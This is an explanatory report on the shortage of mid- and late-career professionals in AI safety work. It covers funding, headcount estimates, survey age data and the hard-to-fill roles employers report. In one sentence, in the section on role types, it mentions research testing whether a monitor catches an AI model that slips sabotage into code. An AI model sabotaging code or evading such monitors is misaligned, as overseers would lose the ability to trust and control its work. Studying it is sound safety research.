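# Why experienced professionals are scarce in AI safety and existential-risk work, and what has been tried to bring them in

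## The field, its jobs and the career stages in question

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of its funders also pay for work on pandemics and nuclear war, though most of their existential-risk money now goes to AI.

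The workforce is small and younger than in most professions. Its organisations say they struggle to hire experienced managers and operators, yet they turn away many applicants with long careers. This is partly because of how the field developed, who funds it and what its employers mean by experience.

### Employers and origins

Technical researchers study the inner workings of AI models to learn why they behave as they do, test them for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. Policy specialists draft bills, advise officials and write standards. Others keep the organisations running or bring new people into the field.

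AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. People also work on AI safety at nonprofit research groups like Redwood Research and METR, university labs, and think tanks like the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Governments employ others at the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office.

Most of these bodies are recent. Among the oldest are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. An online community of self-described rationalists formed around some of the same thinkers and used its forum, LessWrong, to debate what a machine smarter than its makers might do. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, came a little later. Much of its early work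 sought cheap ways to save lives in poor countries, but part of the movement came to think that preventing extinction would do even more good. The movement brought the field donors, career advice and a habit of recruiting at universities.

The student groups mattered a good deal. MATS, now a leading AI safety fellowship, began as a part-time project of Stanford students, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Fellowships are fixed-term training or research placements, usually lasting a few months, and are a main way into the field. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It credits much of that growth to field-building, work that brings people, money and organisations into a field rather than doing its research or policy directly. When the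 field's largest funder surveyed several hundred people in it, over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path. Both organisations have a stake in field-building, since 80,000 Hours runs such projects and the funder pays for them. A survey of people who joined the field also cannot show how many would have come anyway.

Written output also grew. The number of new preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a venue for technical discussion, rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022, according to a paper cited in the discussion under a 2022 forum post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*.

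### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it changed its name, it put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures is still its main source of money, but other donors supplied over $200 million of the $1 billion or more that it directed in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

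AI has quickly become a much larger part of the field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Biosecurity, which covers protection against natural and engineered pandemics, received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

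Other funders are growing too. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest on the funding platform Manifund. Many are its compiler's best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
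| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving differs from the $351 million above because it adds up the public grants of two of the organisation's funds. With the smaller funders included, these numbers give Coefficient Giving about 70% of the total in 2025 and a little over half in 2026, so its view of what the field needs has a large effect on which jobs exist. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, also covers nuclear risk. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* lists six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones going into 2026.

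A nonprofit usually relies on several such grants at once. The research group FAR.AI secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal backers. AI companies pay their own safety staff and contribute a little to outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists together put just over $10 million into a fund set up in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

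Individuals and very new projects have had separate sources of funding. One of the best known, the Long-Term Future Fund, has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. It is now closing, and EA Funds has started a Transformative AI Fund in its place with about $1 million of seed money.

Much more funding may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed on the stock market. The forecast covers all causes, and only some of the money would reach AI safety. Anthropic has since listed. The money depends on the fortunes of the companies the field scrutinises. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who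 finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash in the companies' value could hit many funders at once. That risk matters to anyone thinking of leaving a secure job for a grant-funded one.

### How many people work in it

The most detailed public count, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. A full-time equivalent is one full-time post, or several part-time posts that add up to one. The total of about 1,100 is up from about 400 in a 2022 estimate by the same person. The compiler searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and then made an intuitive guess for each.

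Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2026. The growth rates reported with it were about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest. If those rates had continued, the field would have had roughly 1,400 people (600 × 1.21 + 500 × 1.30) by September 2026. Funding has grown considerably faster, so the real figure might be higher, but Coefficient Giving is also encouraging grantees to spend more on computing power and salaries, neither of which adds staff by itself.

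I would be misleading to treat any of these totals as precise.

People who knew particular organisations soon found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 technical staff, but one of the center's members put the number nearer 18. It gives Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The list also includes one organisation twice.

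The bigger gaps arise because the count includes only people at organisations that the compiler recognised as doing AI safety. It therefore misses many academics in ordinary university departments and a number of Chinese institutes. Company staff are especially hard to count. For OpenAI, the compiler lists 25 people in technical and governance work combined. Six months later, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gave a rough tally of about 373 people focused on making AI safe at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their employees, with around 200 of them at OpenAI. OpenAI's safety staff can hardly have grown eightfold in half a year, so most of the difference must come from what each count treats as a safety job.

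The 2025 count, the best available figure for the field's size, classifies organisations rather than jobs, so it doesn't show how many people work as managers, recruiters or finance directors. For example, it places everyone at MATS, which trains researchers, and Constellation, which provides workspace and runs fellowships, under technical research, including any accounting staff.

### The types of role

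Research is the most familiar kind of job. A researcher at Redwood might build a test of whether a monitoring system catches an AI model that slips sabotage into code. A typical policy job is advising on technology bills in a legislator's office.

Operations means running an organisation, including its finances, hiring, legal matters, events and internal systems. The head of operations at a small nonprofit might sign the lease, fix the payroll and organise a hiring round in the same week. Research managers plan, support and supervise other people's research. A research manager at a fellowship might meet each fellow regularly and help restart stalled projects, without writing any of the resulting papers.

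Field-building includes many kinds of work, such as training writers in AI journalism and supporting their work in newsrooms, as staff at the Tarbell Fellowship do. Grantmakers decide or recommend where a funder's money should go. Two grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. Leaders set an organisation's direction and answer for the result, as Geoffrey Irving does at Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

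These categories overlap, and writers divide them differently. 80,000 Hours puts research management and grantmaking under field-building, so when it says field-builders are hard to hire, it may mean any of several different jobs. The field also uses "generalist" for people in non-research roles such as operations, programme management, recruiting and organisation-building. Elsewhere the word suggests someone without a specialism, so an experienced finance director could easily miss that it applies to them.

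### What counts as experienced

Mid-career means roughly 10 to 25 years of work experience, and late-career more than 25. Many sources define these stages differently or not at all, and they often treat age, years of work, seniority and experience outside the field as interchangeable.

Age is a poor guide to years worked. A 45-year-old may have worked for two decades, or for eight years after a late doctorate and time at home with children. Years worked do not determine a person's standing either. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes fellows ranging from an 18-year-old computer science student to a software engineer with 20 years of experience. The engineer is well into mid-career, but both are trainees for those nine weeks.

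Programmes for experienced people tend to select for seniority, meaning rank and responsibility. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic residency for "established technical leaders" and a fellowship called M3 for "senior security professionals". Neither description specifies years of experience, so a 30-year-old who runs a security team could plausibly fit the second.

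Experienced professionals also differ in where they gained their experience. Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026 after 16 years in the nonprofit sector, most recently as chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, according to EA Funds. Watine is mid-career by years and senior by rank, but has worked largely in another field.

If only a few dozen people worked full time on AI risk in 2017, at most a few dozen can have ten years of such work now. Someone with five years in AI safety is experienced by the field's standards. An organisation that wants a manager with 15 years of practice will nearly always have to hire someone who gained most of it outside the field.

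Those people may lack context, the hiring managers' word for working knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations, priorities and customs. Employers also look for mission alignment, which means commitment to the organisation's aims (not the alignment of AI systems). A hospital administrator with 25 years of experience might be able to run a research institute better than anyone now in the field, but have no ready way to show context or mission alignment. A recent graduate who spent two years organising a student AI safety group can often show both.

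## What the surveys show about age

Nobody appears to have published age data for the AI safety workforce as a whole. The longest series of age data covers a related group, the effective altruism community. For AI safety itself there are only a few partial samples, mostly of researchers and trainees.

### Ten years of the EA Survey

The EA Survey is a voluntary questionnaire for people who consider themselves at least loosely part of the movement. It drew 2,513 valid responses in 2019, 2,166 in 2020 and 2,078 in 2024. The first round, in 2014, was much smaller, with fewer than 900 people answering some of the basic questions.

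| Survey year | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27.4 | 25 |
| 2015 | 28.4 | 26 |
| 2017 | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2018 | 31.0 | 28 |
| 2019 | 30.7 | 28 |
| 2020 | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2022 | 30.6 | 29 |
| 2024 | 32.4 | 31 |

About 80% of the people who answered the *EA Survey 2020*, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, were under 35, and the number of respondents fell sharply from that age. People aged 35 and over made up a smaller share of the sample than women or non-white respondents.

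David Moss, who writes up the survey results, gave the 2024 figures in a reply to the forum post *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* (2025). People first got involved at a median age of 24 and a mean age of 26.7. The mean is higher because a minority join much later in life.

Surveys can't draw a random sample of the effective altruism community because no complete list of its members exists. Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, warned that the survey over-represents people who follow the movement's newsletters and websites. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* also acknowledges the problem of high non-response. These biases probably make the community look younger than it is, because less engaged people are more likely to skip the survey, and the least engaged respondents in 2020 were considerably older than the rest. Dullaghan also cautioned that researchers had used different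 rules for including and excluding people over the years, so a small change like the dip in 2020 may not reflect a real change in the community.

The rise in the median age over ten years is harder to dismiss. It went up by six years, from 25 to 31. If everyone in the 2014 survey had stayed and nobody had joined, it would have gone up by ten, to 35. Younger people must have kept arriving or older people must have kept leaving. Since the median joining age is 24, new arrivals probably account for most of the difference.

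That holds for the decade as a whole, but not for its last two years. Between 2022 and 2024 the median age rose by two years, as it would if nobody new had joined. People did still join, but about 40% fewer people answered the survey, and undergraduates made up only 9% of respondents, compared with 18% in 2020. Fewer young people seem to be joining, at least among those who answer surveys. Only about a quarter of the people who answered in 2022 did so again in 2024, so each survey largely covers different people.

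The average age appears to have risen mainly because members have been in the community for longer. In 2024, the mean age was 32.4 and the mean joining age was 26.7, so the average respondent had been involved for 5.7 years. Dullaghan reported 3.8 years for 2019. The increase of 1.9 years is about as large as the rise in mean age over the same period. There is little sign that the community has started to recruit many 45-year-olds.

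Most of these respondents don't work on existential risk. In 2024 only 29% said full-time work on an impactful cause was their main way of doing good, and that includes work on animal welfare and global poverty. Nearly a quarter were students. An engineer on a company's safety team who has no interest in effective altruism would never see the survey. The survey's medians describe a community that supplies many of the field's recruits, but they can't be used to estimate the age of the field's staff.

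### Conferences

EA Global is the movement's main conference series, and many people go to it to look for work or to hire. *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* gives a guess, based on walking around the Bay Area event in February 2025, that the average age was in the mid-20s. Even people in their mid to late 40s seemed rare. A forum user replied with figures from the feedback survey, showing a mean age of 30 and a median of 29, and added that people consistently guess too low.

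The attendee's guess was off by about five years, so impressions formed at conferences should be treated with caution. The feedback survey covers only the attendees who filled it in. Still, both indicate that attendees were young, and the figures are slightly lower than those for the community as a whole. In one reply, a 50-year-old who had discovered effective altruism at 40 suggested that this is because older members mostly see donations as their way of contributing, so groups and conferences are less useful to them than to people with career ambitions.

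### AI safety researchers and trainees

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and about 250 members of the EA community who did not do this work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports that most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the EA group were over 30. The alignment researchers were also newer, with about 40% involved for two years or more, compared with roughly 65% of the EA group.

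AE Studio's data are the closest thing to a survey of the research workforce, but the sample probably leans junior. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. They included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but also people who listed training programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp as their organisation. Some 18% described themselves as leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, though in a field this new that doesn't imply a long career.

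The clearest figure for people entering the field comes from MATS. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, put the median age of its fellows at 27 in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The youngest are 18, because the programme can't take minors, and Kidd thought the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. About 20% had no bachelor's degree, and about 15% had a doctorate.

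A crude estimate puts the median age of the whole workforce at about 30, assuming that people enter at a median age of 27 and nobody leaves. The field has been growing by something like 25% a year, and at that rate half its members would have joined within about the last three years. Senior hires from industry or government would raise the median, but nobody has published how many there are.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* breaks down the 2,210 applicants for summer 2026 by education and student status, but not by age. Education is a poor substitute for age. The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, which might suggest an older pool, and then dropped to 8% in 2026. But the 2026 shares add up to only 75%, so the drop may reflect missing answers rather than a change in who applied.

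No ages appear to have been published for people who take BlueDot Impact's introductory courses, another common first step into the field, or for the staff of biosecurity and nuclear-risk organisations. Biosecurity and nuclear risk are older fields than AI safety and overlap with government, medicine and the military, so their staff could well be older too. The figures for AI safety therefore can't be assumed to hold for existential-risk work in general.

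### Comparison with other workforces

The median age of employed people in the US was 42.1 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 25 years and over*. The figures for individual professions marked 2024 below come from the Bureau's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*.

| Group | Median age |
|---|---|
| MATS fellows, as of January 2026 | 27 |
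| EA Global Bay Area feedback survey, 2025 | 29 |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 31 |
| US software developers, 2024 | 38.8 |
| US computer and mathematical occupations, 2024 | 40.7 |
| All employed people in the US, 2025 | 42.1 |
| US project management specialists, 2024 | 43.0 |
| US managers, 2025 | 46.1 |
| US chief executives, 2025 | 51.6 |

About 20% of EA Survey respondents in 2020 were 35 or over, compared with 58% of software developers. Developers are younger than most professionals, but the gap suggests that the field isn't young simply because it has many programmers.

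The comparison is a little unfair to the EA community because the official figures leave out students without jobs. If the students in the 2024 survey were 22 on average, the other respondents would average about 35.6 (32.4 = 0.233 × 22 + 0.767 × 35.6). That is about three years closer to the ordinary workforce, but still much younger. The American benchmark is also only approximate because the survey is international, with 39% of respondents living in the US in 2019.

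### Why the community is young

Effective altruism is only about 15 years old, but that doesn't explain its members' median age of 31, because a new movement can recruit people of any age. If its members had joined at the ages of the ordinary workforce, the median would have been about 42 from the start. The movement's newness does explain why hardly any 50-year-olds have been members since their youth. As one reply to *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* pointed out, people who came across it in college are still only in their mid-30s.

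The low joining age therefore has to explain most of why the movement is young, and Moss called it a key contributor. He thought the usual explanation for it, that the movement recruits at universities, was "likely over-stated", because university groups bring in only a small minority of people. Most members first hear of effective altruism in more passive ways that are also open to older people. In the 2024 survey, about 8% first heard of it from a local or university group, while 18% heard from somebody they knew and 16% from 80,000 Hours.

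McCurdy, however, reported in *Rekindling the Fire* that university groups came up more often than any other community-building effort, based on the 2022 EA Survey and an unreleased survey by Open Philanthropy. McCurdy was head of groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism and so had reason to stress their value. Moss is probably right that student groups explain little about who has heard of effective altruism, but they may explain more about who becomes committed enough to seek a job in it. In 2024, 31% of respondents said that a group had been important in getting them involved, including 41% of highly engaged members and 19% of the rest.

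Routes outside universities can also favour the young. A 24-year-old choosing a first career has more reason to look up careers advice than a 50-year-old with a mortgage. Word of mouth tends to bring in people close in age to existing members, since a 27-year-old's friends are mostly in their twenties. Rethink Priorities noted that members could also recruit progressively older people as they and their friends age.

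Moss reported that people aged 25–34 or 35–44 were the most likely to have heard of effective altruism, though so few people had heard of it that the estimates were very uncertain. Low awareness might help explain why there are few members over 45, but it can't easily explain a sharp drop at 35 if people just above that age are about as likely to know of the movement as people just below it. In that case, something else must stop them from joining or make them leave.

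Cohort effects come from when people were born or recruited, while age effects come from getting older. A 48-year-old in the forum discussion thought both played a part. One cohort effect is that student groups have existed for only a decade or so. The suggested age effects included seeing few people of one's own age, the cost to a family of donations or a lower salary, and discomfort at taking direction from much younger people. The subjects, AI safety above all, may also be new to somebody who trained decades ago. These are one person's ideas, based partly on experience, but most would apply equally to a job in the field.

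The survey gives weak evidence that older people are more likely to leave the movement. Recent recruits joined at an average age of around 28, compared with around 25 for earlier ones. Rethink Priorities suggested that the movement may have begun to recruit older people, or that it may always have recruited some who then dropped out, leaving mostly young joiners from the early years. If recruits were getting older and staying, the average joining age of all respondents should have risen. It was 27 in 2019 and 26.7 in 2024, which fits better with older recruits dropping out, although changes in the sample could hide a small rise. Tracking the same people across surveys, as the survey team has already done for political views, would show whether older recruits leave at a higher rate.

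### What "underrepresented" means

Whether older people are underrepresented depends on the comparison, and the answers can differ a great deal.

Experienced professionals are scarce in AI safety and existential-risk work compared with the general workforce. About 66% of employed Americans are 35 or over, more than three times the share in the 2020 EA Survey. Sampling bias is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

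An organisation's staff can reasonably be compared with the pool of people who are interested in working there. If one in ten applicants is over 40 and so is one in ten of the people hired, the organisation isn't turning older applicants away at a higher rate, even if most of its staff are young. Checking this requires the ages of applicants. MATS has comparable data for gender. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women who applied to MATS in summer 2026 passed the mentors' bar, with overlapping margins of error. No such figures exist for age, so complaints of age bias in hiring rest on individual accounts. Applicant data would also miss anyone who saw a room of people in their twenties and decided not to apply.

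A young workforce doesn't necessarily have fewer experienced people than it needs. Of the estimated 1,400 or so people in AI safety, about 920 would have to be 35 or over to match the age profile of the US workforce. But only about one in eight American workers is a manager. At the same proportion, the field would have about 180 managers, of whom about 140 would be 35 or over if they were as old as managers elsewhere. If a fifth of the field's staff were 35 or over, as in the 2020 survey, it would already have 280 people in that age group.

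Nearly all of those 280 might be researchers who have never managed anyone. Somebody who starts work at 22 reaches mid-career at 32 and late-career at 47. The median age is 31, so close to half of the community could be at or near mid-career by now, but people with 25 years of experience are probably rare. How much that matters depends on which jobs organisations can't fill.

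## Which experienced people organisations say they cannot find

AI safety organisations report the most trouble filling five kinds of job: chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, research managers, senior researchers who can supervise others, and policy staff with experience inside government. The evidence comes from a handful of small surveys and interview rounds, nearly all run by organisations that train, advise or fund newcomers. A talent shortage is part of the case for these organisations' work. The field is also small, and the same few dozen leaders probably answered several of the surveys, which makes agreement between the surveys weaker evidence than it looks.

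### What employers have reported

80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, cites two surveys in which AI safety organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior programme or people manager. 80,000 Hours ran one survey. An unnamed grantmaker ran the other and doesn't appear to have published it, so outsiders can't check whom it asked or how the jobs ranked.

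For 80,000 Hours' own survey, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people who run AI safety organisations. The short public account, *Survey results* (2025), lists four kinds of people these leaders found hard to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. It gives no counts, and chief of staff is the only one of the career review's posts on the list. Barnes also told readers that they didn't need ten years of experience. Several respondents thought that one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research, so some of the leaders who can't find a chief of staff might accept a capable person in their late twenties.

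Kairos and Constellation, which both run programmes for people entering the field, drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders in the six months to April 2026. These leaders said the hardest posts to fill were non-research ones, and named generalists, founders, communications staff, chiefs of staff, and senior operational people who also know a subject such as cybersecurity or policy. Advertisements for research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, whereas those for other jobs might bring in hundreds of applicants, with zero to five meeting the core requirements.

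Those requirements were strong mission alignment, meaningful context and general competence. They didn't include a long career, so the figures show a shortage of acceptable applicants, which isn't quite the same as a shortage of experienced ones. Kairos and Constellation published the figures to announce a three-month residency for generalists, and thought that ambitious junior people could learn to do the jobs.

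The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* came closer to asking for experience. They wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. They also looked for a strong record on similar projects outside AI safety, although a few impressive projects could substitute for years of work. BlueDot's composite profiles include an engineer who has led and expanded a team, a communications lead who has managed large budgets, and a policy lead who has worked directly with government. BlueDot recommended its own course as the way to gain context.

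A Rethink Priorities survey provides some evidence of how much employers value seniority. It covered 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of decision-makers from effective altruism's community-building organisations. Respondents rated leadership and strategy at 6.8 out of 7 for its value to the movement over the next five years, higher than any other skill. They also estimated how much money would compensate their organisation for a disappointing hiring round, and the table gives their average answers.

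| Outcome of the hiring round | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

An empty senior post costs about five times as much as an empty junior one, according to these answers. The dollar amounts are unreliable because individual answers typically ranged over a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few very high ones pull up the averages. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found the questions too difficult. Respondents were also thinking about effective altruism as a whole, and the organisers had chosen many of them for their knowledge of branding and funding.

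The ratio between senior and junior hires is more reliable, since the median answers also differed by a factor of four or five. Rethink Priorities suspected that pay differs by less than that at many of these organisations. If employers meant their answers, they could afford to offer experienced people much more. They should also be reluctant to leave a senior post empty, because hiring their second-choice candidate would still be worth nearly $1 million more to them than hiring no one.

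Job advertisements, by contrast, show what employers asked for when they were hiring. Żurek (2026), in *What 3,654 Job Postings Tell Us About Talent Needs in AI Safety*, counted the skill labels on jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. Of these jobs, 349 were leadership posts, with words such as "chief", "head" or "director" in the title.

| Main skill listed | Share of leadership posts |
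|---|---|
| Management | 52.4% |
| Operations | 35.5% |
| Policy | 33.8% |
| Strategy | 27.2% |
| Research | 8.6% |

Research was a main skill in 43% of all the jobs, so employers seem to want quite different skills in their leaders. But the labels cover only the most important skills, and an employer may expect a director to understand the research without listing it. Żurek also expected senior jobs to be heavily under-represented, since organisations fill many of them without advertising. And it isn't possible to tell from an advertisement whether the employer found anybody.

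The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs that were open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and 6% were open to people at the start of their careers. A count on a single day exaggerates the share of jobs that take a long time to fill, because it is much more likely to include a director's post that stays open for six months than an internship that closes in three weeks. But if that explains the large share of senior titles, it also suggests that senior jobs are hard to fill.

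### What an empty post holds up

A chief operating officer helps to make an organisation's main decisions and then builds the systems to carry them out, including its management structure, pay and hiring. Junior staff or an outside firm can handle payroll and taxes, but growth is harder to delegate. 80,000 Hours knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Somebody has to decide how to choose the new staff, what to pay them and who will manage them. Without a senior operator, that work falls to the director and the researchers, or the organisation grows more slowly.

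Some organisations have tried to manage without anyone experienced in operations. At one, people with no operations background ran operations and made decisions as researchers would, and the organisation then had to correct their work and train them. At another, which was six years old, a staff member found no record of how it had made its decisions and had to track down former employees to reconstruct its history.

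The career review's ideal candidate has led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to over 100. Hardly anyone could have done that within AI safety, because few organisations in the field have been that large. Operations leadership is probably the clearest case of a job that needs someone from outside the field.

The shortage doesn't extend to every administrative job. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, legal work and human resources, from "soft ops", such as programme and talent management. Employers can usually fill finance and legal jobs with experienced professionals who know little about AI safety, but they want programme managers to understand the field well enough to spot opportunities. There are few finance and legal openings, though. Each skill appeared in only 1.2% of the advertisements that Żurek counted.

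A chief of staff takes work off a leader, usually the chief executive. One told 80,000 Hours that they had led an important hiring round and drafted the chief executive's public communications, which left the chief executive free for more urgent strategic questions. Without a chief of staff, the leader does all of this and puts off decisions that nobody else can make. In a comment encouraging people to apply for jobs at Coefficient Giving, a new chief of staff there wrote that its team for global catastrophic risks was "stretched really thin" and that some of the opportunities it couldn't pursue were painful to leave. The writer was trying to attract applicants, and so had a reason to stress the need.

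Organisations start to need research managers as they grow. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 anonymous interviews that MATS held in early 2024 with researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. Groups with fewer than ten staff could usually rely on their founders' people skills. At around 20 staff, they strongly needed "amplifiers", the report's term for people who know enough to be useful as researchers but are better at managing people and projects. Too few were arriving from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving into management.

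The need extended beyond small nonprofits. According to a comment on the forum copy of *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, considered management its most important role at the time.

Research management roles were still hard to fill two years later, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which summarises a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS. People who care about AI safety generally want to do the research themselves. Kidd thought that project managers, people managers and executive coaches could do the job well without being great researchers. When nobody fills the role, a senior researcher has to plan and review other people's projects on top of doing their own. In some organisations, researchers have become managers out of duty and learned the work from courses and AI tools.

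Policy organisations need people who know how government works. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and they described many technically strong candidates who didn't know which US agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. An organisation staffed only by such people can write a sound proposal for testing AI models, but may send it to the wrong office or publish it after the relevant bill has left committee. Much of the necessary knowledge is about timing and relationships, and people learn it by working in government.

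It is less clear that policy hires need long experience. The leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, though MATS Research held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. Eligibility requirements may also make hiring harder. A government post can require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many other policy jobs require living in Washington or Brussels.

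Information security may belong on the list too. It was a main skill in 314 of the 645 advertisements from AI companies that Żurek counted, more than listed research or software engineering. Coefficient Giving also wants the security experts it hires as grantmakers to have several years of experience. But a large technology company needs security staff whether or not it worries about existential risk, so the advertisements don't show how hard these people are to find.

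### Why a lack of supervisors keeps juniors out

The main finding of 23 interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025 was that a shortage of senior researchers limits how many other people an organisation can employ. John Teichman carried out all the interviews and wrote up his impressions, so there are no figures for how many people held each view.

A new researcher needs somebody to help choose a question, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and advise when to give up on it. A senior researcher can do this well for only a few people at once. Suppose a group has three senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. Once it has nine juniors, a grant for six more junior salaries won't help it train more people, because nobody has time to supervise them.

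The group can still spend the money on people who need little supervision, so it looks for researchers who can set their own direction and contribute right away. These researchers are usually experienced, and other groups are looking for them too. A bad hire would use up supervision that the group can't replace, so it also becomes very cautious about whom it accepts. The juniors it turns away don't get the practice they need to become supervisors themselves, so the shortage continues.

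Training programmes add to the number of job candidates. Kairos and Constellation expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, which is a lot for such a small field. Teichman's interviewees valued fellowships as a way to observe candidates, but often found three months too short to tell who could work without close supervision.

Some larger organisations had enough senior people to supervise more staff, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring. AI companies also need senior software engineers to build safety measures into their products, work that usually requires years of industry experience. They mostly fill those jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, so there are few openings for experienced outsiders.

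Professionals from other fields can solve part of the supervision problem. A good project manager can keep work on schedule and help a struggling employee, which gives a senior researcher time to supervise more people. But a project manager usually can't judge which experiment is worth running. Teichman's interviewees called this judgement "research taste", and he described it as perhaps the hardest skill to develop. According to yams and colleagues, even strong experimental researchers from outside could need six months or more of extra training, so recruiting them wouldn't provide supervisors immediately.

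AI tools seem to be making experience more valuable. Teichman heard that senior engineers got much more out of coding agents than junior ones. The senior engineers recognised badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accepted the code and built on it until somebody had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who could judge results, set priorities and direct AI systems. 80,000 Hours made a similar case for mid-career managers, who could check AI output and coordinate teams of people and AI agents.

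These are impressions and forecasts from about a year ago, and nobody measured the difference between senior and junior engineers. AI systems may also get better at the kind of judgement that now favours experienced people. When a reader asked how well the 2024 interviews had predicted demand, MATS Research replied that it hadn't formally checked, though its categories of researcher still seemed sound. In both 2024 and late 2025, employers mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established line of research, but by late 2025 most of the technical organisations expected people who could open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

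### Whether new money has changed demand

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, too recently for any hiring survey to show the effect. Most of the expected donations haven't arrived yet. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the company's seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

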